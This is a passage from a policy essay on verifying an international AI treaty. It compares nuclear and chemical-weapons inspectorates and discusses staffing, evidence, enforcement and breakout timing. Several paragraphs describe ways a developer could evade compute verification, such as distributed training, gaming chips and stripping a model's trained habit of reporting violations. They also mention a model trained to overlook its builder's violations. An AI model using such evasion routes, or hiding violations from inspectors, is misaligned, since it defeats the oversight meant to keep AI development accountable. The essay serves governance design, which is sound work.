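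Research is much harder to measure than computing hardware, and watching thousands of scientists would be far more intrusive than metering power. Scher and colleagues say their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but advances in AI would weaken it. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute or ability could hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give societies time to prepare for new AI capabilities before those capabilities spread.

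A sensor that looks for training would not flag automated AI research, because agents that write code and design experiments are doing inference. Repeating their work could show that a particular model had produced a piece of code, but someone would still have to decide whether writing that code counted as AI research. Choussat and Khoja suggest having inspectors examine the jobs that use the most compute and limiting how long agents may work by themselves. Automation could also leave fewer employees who know enough to report a violation. Baker and colleagues mention training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, but a developer that wanted to cheat could remove that behaviour.

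Spreading a training run across many places would make it harder to find. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ operations in 18 days if they lost no efficiency. Slow connections between the sites would make training take longer, but researchers are getting better at training models this way. Harack and colleagues assume that this method will eventually work almost as well as training in one place, so they want verification to cover small data centres too.

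A cheat would still have to obtain 1,600 chips for those hundred sites without leaving gaps in the factories' records. The cheat might avoid this by using powerful gaming processors, some of which Harack and colleagues consider nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Tracking AI chips would not reveal a network of thousands of ordinary computers. Baker and colleagues think such a network would probably need many accomplices, so the verifier's best chance of discovering it would be for one of them to talk.

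## What would make an AI inspectorate independent?

Inspectors have to read the meters in a data centre, draw the random samples and report the results. A rival would have little reason to believe inspectors employed by the developer's own government. Calling them independent would not help unless the rival could see how they were independent in practice.

The rival could ask who appoints and pays the inspectors, who decides where they go, who owns their instruments and data, who makes the finding and who can block it. It would also want to know whether the leader has to admit the same inspectors as everyone else. The IAEA and the OPCW differ on these points, as do two other bodies. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors for detecting nuclear explosions. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by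 Hans Blix, searched Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member states | Member states | Member states | Iraq, through the UN |
| Who chooses the sites | The agency, mostly among declared sites | Staff for routine visits, any member for a challenge | Any member, if the council agrees | UNMOVIC |
| Who sees the raw data | The agency, in confidence | The organisation, in confidence | Every member | UNMOVIC, in confidence |
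| Who judges | A board of 35 states | A council of 41 states and the full conference | Each member, and a council of 51 states | The Security Council |
| Do the strongest states accept the same inspections? | No | Yes, with some American exceptions | Yes | No, it inspected only Iraq |

The CTBTO's council and its right to send inspectors exist only on paper, because the test-ban treaty of 1996 is not yet in force.

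### Who appoints and pays the inspectors?

UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, which usually went on paying them. After American intelligence misused those inspections, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999 and gave the new body's staff UN contracts and salaries. The money came from 0.8 per cent of the revenue from oil that Iraq sold under UN supervision. Iraq therefore paid for the inspections but could not choose the inspectors or withhold the money.

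Blix accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them his inspectors' findings in exchange. Some former inspectors complained that the new rules kept out experienced weapons specialists, most of whom worked for governments. UNMOVIC's reports on Iraq still proved more accurate than the American case for war. One example is not enough to establish how much the contracts contributed to that accuracy.

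The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) has similar rules. It limits the director-general to two four-year terms, bars staff from taking instructions from any government, and requires the organisation to recruit from as many countries as it can without lowering its standards. The organisation had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025 (CTBTO, 2025).

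A large contributor can still put pressure on the head of an inspectorate. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the OPCW's members to dismiss its first director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani believed they wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was considering an invasion. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his job back.

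The inspected state may also have a say in who inspects it. Countries can reject individual IAEA inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced specialists in uranium enrichment.

### Who chooses the sites?

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, to check the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. They correctly reported that none was missing. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on a secret bomb programme, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha, where the inspectors had no routine right to go. The inspectors had nothing to gain from protecting Iraq, but they missed the programme because Iraq's declaration determined where they looked.

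In 1992 the agency's board confirmed that it could demand special inspections of undeclared sites. The agency also began using satellite images, intelligence from member states, and cloth swabs that can pick up tiny particles of uranium from a wall. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, under which states report more of their nuclear work and let inspectors into more places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

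The IAEA now compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with information from other sources (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). One of its databases collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts then check the entries by hand. Krawec thinks a public database of this kind would be one of the easiest tools to copy for AI, because researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer.

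Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council (31 states) vote within 12 hours to stop it. Yet no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments that suspected a breach preferred to raise it privately or announce it themselves. A search that found nothing would have helped the accused and might have provoked a challenge in return.

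Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours, so 22 states can stop it by voting against it or not voting. If a third of each treaty's council supported an inspection, a third opposed it and a third abstained, the inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons treaty but not under the test-ban treaty.

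If a country makes a frivolous request, the test-ban council can make it pay for the request, suspend its right to ask for inspections, or bar it from the council for a time.

### Who holds the evidence?

The countries that host the CTBTO's monitoring stations own and operate them, although the organisation sets the technical standards and pays many of the costs. Each station's data carry a digital signature and a satellite time stamp, so anyone can detect whether the data were altered on the way to the organisation's headquarters in Vienna. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, the data "belong to the Member States", which receive both the raw recordings and the analysis. The organisation sends out a first, automatic list of events within an hour and a list checked by analysts within two days. Each state then judges suspicious events for itself.

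A host country can still switch off a monitoring station. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile range released radiation and killed at least five people. Within a week, four monitoring stations in Russia stopped sending data. Stations in other countries kept working, so Russia could limit the evidence but not control all of it.

The OPCW cannot publish everything it collects because some of it would help people make chemical weapons. Instead, it relies on a network of designated laboratories, which must keep taking proficiency tests, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). If laboratories in different countries get the same result from one sample, an outsider has less reason to suspect any one government's chemists.

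### An alleged nuclear test in China

On 6 February 2026 the American arms control official Thomas DiNanno accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, describes this as the first direct American charge that China had broken its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. DiNanno said China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. China denied the charge and called it a pretext for new American tests. The United States did have a stake in the matter, since President Trump had announced in October 2025 that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others.

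That same day, the CTBTO replied that its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day in question. CTBTO (2026) added that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), a Chinese ambassador used the first part of this reply as a rebuttal. The rebuttal was weak because the network might have missed a much smaller test.

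On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said the alleged Chinese test took place at 9:18 GMT and had a magnitude of 2.75. The recording came from a seismic station in Kazakhstan, which Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies as part of the CTBTO's network. The organisation then confirmed that it had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart and both far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT. In its second statement, the CTBTO (2026) said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

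Other scientists could examine the signal for themselves. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found a wave pattern consistent with an explosion. But its head of seismology, Ben Dando, pointed out in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so an earthquake remained possible. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed three days of the network's recordings with a more sensitive method. He found 30 events in the region, compared with one in the official bulletin. Most fell in a nine-hour stretch of each day, which suggested mining and other industry. His list was generated automatically and still needed an analyst's review, and he did not decide whether any event was a test.

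The size of the signal does not settle whether it came from a nuclear test. Dando thought it would correspond to perhaps tens of tonnes of TNT if nobody had muffled the explosion. Liang cites an estimate that a cavity in rock could make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a signal that looked like 10 tonnes could have come from 200 to 400 tonnes. But Kitov notes that gas from an explosion in hard rock may leak through cracks and reveal it. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports no sign of a test in commercial satellite images, but calls the public evidence inconclusive.

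Because of the shared network, nobody had to rely on the American government to know when the ground shook or how strongly. The cause was harder to judge, and people who started with different views of China could still reasonably disagree about it, like the two analysts in the first section who looked at the same photographs. Yeaw might have been able to narrow that disagreement, but he would not say whether the United States had other intelligence.

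The treaty's remedy is an on-site inspection, in which a team could look for radioactive traces and, with the council's approval, drill. Inspections can't begin until nine more countries ratify the treaty. Those nine include the United States, the accuser, and China, the accused, so both have helped to keep inspectors out. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled blasts, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*.

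### Who makes the finding, and who can block it?

In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team from the UN and the OPCW to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal. The following June the OPCW's members, none of which has a veto there, voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself name those responsible. In its first report, in April 2020, the OPCW's new team blamed Syria's government for two sarin attacks in 2017, as Al-Bab recounts. Syria's declared stockpile had been destroyed three years before those attacks.

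The team works only on Syria. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* reports that Ukraine has asked for an independent body to identify perpetrators on its territory. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* instead welcomes an offer of technical help for a Ukrainian-led investigation. That might produce good evidence, but Ukraine, the accuser, would be in charge.

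The test-ban treaty separates finding facts from judging compliance. Inspectors would report what they found and how much access they had, and any inspector who disagreed could attach separate observations. The inspected state would have 48 hours to comment on the draft. Every member would then receive the report, and the council would consider whether there had been a breach and whether the accuser had abused its rights. The accuser and the inspected state could speak but not vote on the request for an inspection.

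Powerful states can also weaken rules that formally apply to everyone equally. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons under OPCW inspection in 2023. But a 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. If an AI treaty allowed similar exceptions, the country leading in AI would probably use them at its most important data centres.

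### When inspectors lose access

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025, after Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. It had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency has been unable to establish where that uranium is now. Another war began in February 2026. In September inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, but they have not been to Iran's other nuclear facilities.

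Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the attacks began. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* describes a November 2026 report in which the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. This is not a finding that Iran has diverted any. Iran denies seeking a bomb, and the war gave it a reason to fear disclosing where its remaining material was. But inspectors outside the country cannot tell whether Iran is withholding that information to protect the material or to hide a violation.

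Although the agency was independent, it could not get its inspectors back in. The day before the first attacks, 19 of its board's 35 members had voted to find Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iranian officials later accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext to attack. An AI inspectorate might face the same accusation if it reported a violation at a data centre and somebody bombed the site soon afterwards.

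### What happens after detection?

In "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that governments had given much more thought to detecting violations than to how they would respond. A potential violator fears detection only if it expects the response to outweigh what it gains by cheating. It may therefore work as hard at escaping the penalty as at hiding the breach. Iklé also worried that democracies might be slow to respond, because voters would have to accept new military spending.

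His point adds a term to the inspection game from the second section. If *r* is the chance that other states respond to a breach they have detected, cheating stops being worthwhile when

*p* × *r* ≥ *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*)

When *g* is 1 and *L* is 4, this product must reach 20 per cent. Inspectors who catch 90 per cent of breaches will not deter anyone if governments act on only one finding in five, because the product is then 18 per cent.

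North Korea tested the IAEA's reforms soon after the board adopted them. In 1992 samples from North Korea's reprocessing plant suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and in 1993 the agency demanded access to two undeclared sites. North Korea refused. The inspectors had done their job, but they had no control over the response. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and in 1994 the United States promised it fuel oil and two civilian reactors if it froze its nuclear programme.

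More recent cases look similar. The Chemical Weapons Convention has "no real enforcement mechanism", according to Al-Bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020). The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. When the Council met in October, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda, which passed with 11 votes, as Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports. That vote was procedural, so they could not veto it, but either could veto new sanctions.

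Under the draft AI agreement from Scher and colleagues, states would respond to violations first with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt dangerous projects if those failed. These measures might work against a small country but seem less likely to work against the United States or China. If either violated the agreement, the other might have no better response than to resume its own development.

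### Staffing an AI inspectorate

Most people who understand large training runs work for the developers or used to. An AI inspectorate could copy UNMOVIC's contracts, but UN salaries would not attract many of these people. A small levy on chip sales could pay for higher salaries. A 0.1 per cent levy would raise $100 million from every $100 billion of sales, and the developers would have no say in how the inspectorate spent the money.

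Inspectors would also need rules about their past and future jobs. The rules could bar them from inspecting companies where they had recently worked, and from joining a developer for two years after leaving the inspectorate. This would shrink an already small pool of candidates, so the inspectorate would have to train its own. Inspected countries would probably insist on a right to reject some inspectors, but a treaty could limit each country to a fixed number of rejections a year.

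Inspectors would see secrets that could be worth billions of dollars. The test-ban network shares all its data with every member, which is possible because a seismic recording reveals little about the station's host. An AI inspectorate could not do the same, since a training log might reveal how to build the model. It could instead give all parties the chip counts, power readings and fingerprints of the logs, and keep code and models inside a neutral data centre. Governments could then repeat part of the analysis, but would have to trust the inspectors about the rest.

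### Relying on the leader's technology

An inspectorate would probably have to buy chips from an American company to check developers' computations, since a computation may not repeat exactly on a different type of chip. It might also want an AI model to search the developers' records, and the best models would come from the companies under inspection. A model running in the leader's data centre would be a poor choice, because the leader could change it or cut off access.

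The inspectors could instead run two models from rival countries on their own computers and check anything that either one flagged. Suppose each model misses 20 per cent of suspicious records and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent ones. If their mistakes are independent, the pair will miss only 4 per cent of suspicious records but wrongly flag almost 10 per cent of innocent ones. The improvement would be smaller if the models were trained on similar data and so tended to miss the same things. But a builder that had trained its model to ignore its own violations could no longer count on the inspectors missing them.

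### Inspecting before a breakout

The inspection schedules in existing treaties are too slow for some AI violations. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in three days. Test-ban inspectors would have up to six days after a request to arrive, and would send their first report within 25 days of the council's approval. In a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, the host gets 12 hours' notice and can then take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors in, about five days in total.

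Inspectors who arrived late might still find evidence in the logs, just as test-ban inspectors might find radioactive gas. But one small secret nuclear test would not give a country a new arsenal, whereas a finished AI model could be put to use the same day, and copies could already be elsewhere. If a breakout might take only days, inspectors and their meters would have to be in the building before anyone suspected a violation.

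Inspectors could also have the power to order a pause while they investigated. If chips rent for $2 an hour, stopping 10,000 of them for five days would cost about $2.4 million. That is small compared with the harm of a missed breakout, though pausing a million chips would cost $240 million. Rivals might then demand pauses just to slow each other down, so an accuser whose request proved abusive should have to pay.

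### Two countries or many?

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of their proposed agreement, through an executive council that could later admit others. A technical body would coordinate verification, but each country could also gather its own evidence. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is more flexible when fewer parties have to approve changes to it. A council of two could settle the rules quickly, and each side would have the expertise to challenge the other.

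A smaller inspectorate would also protect secrets more easily. If each inspector independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 18 per cent with 20 inspectors and 87 per cent with 200.

A council of only the United States and China could not resolve a serious dispute, because each member could block a finding against itself. The American-Soviet commission of the 1970s had the same weakness. Other countries would have to rely on what the two members chose to tell them, and the two might agree to overlook each other's violations while enforcing the limits on everyone else. Those countries would see the arrangement as a cap that favored the two leaders.

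Other countries might not cooperate on those terms, and the United States and China would need their cooperation. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, using machines from the Netherlands. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the limits elsewhere, another country's developers would probably catch up within a couple of years.

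A multilateral body could offer these countries a vote and access to some of the data. It would be slower, and its members might vote with their allies. Such a body can operate on a large scale. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak. But the IAEA took decades to build, and Krawec rates a compulsory inventory of AI hardware as hard to achieve soon because no central body exists to demand one.

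The two designs can be combined, as the IAEA's arrangements with Euratom and with Argentina and Brazil suggest. American and Chinese inspectors could work in each other's most sensitive data centres, while an international staff kept the register of chips, received the meter readings and made its own random checks. If the two governments disagreed, the international staff could publish what the shared instruments recorded. This would work only if the treaty gave the staff access to the disputed sites from the start, since a government accused of cheating would be unlikely to grant access later.
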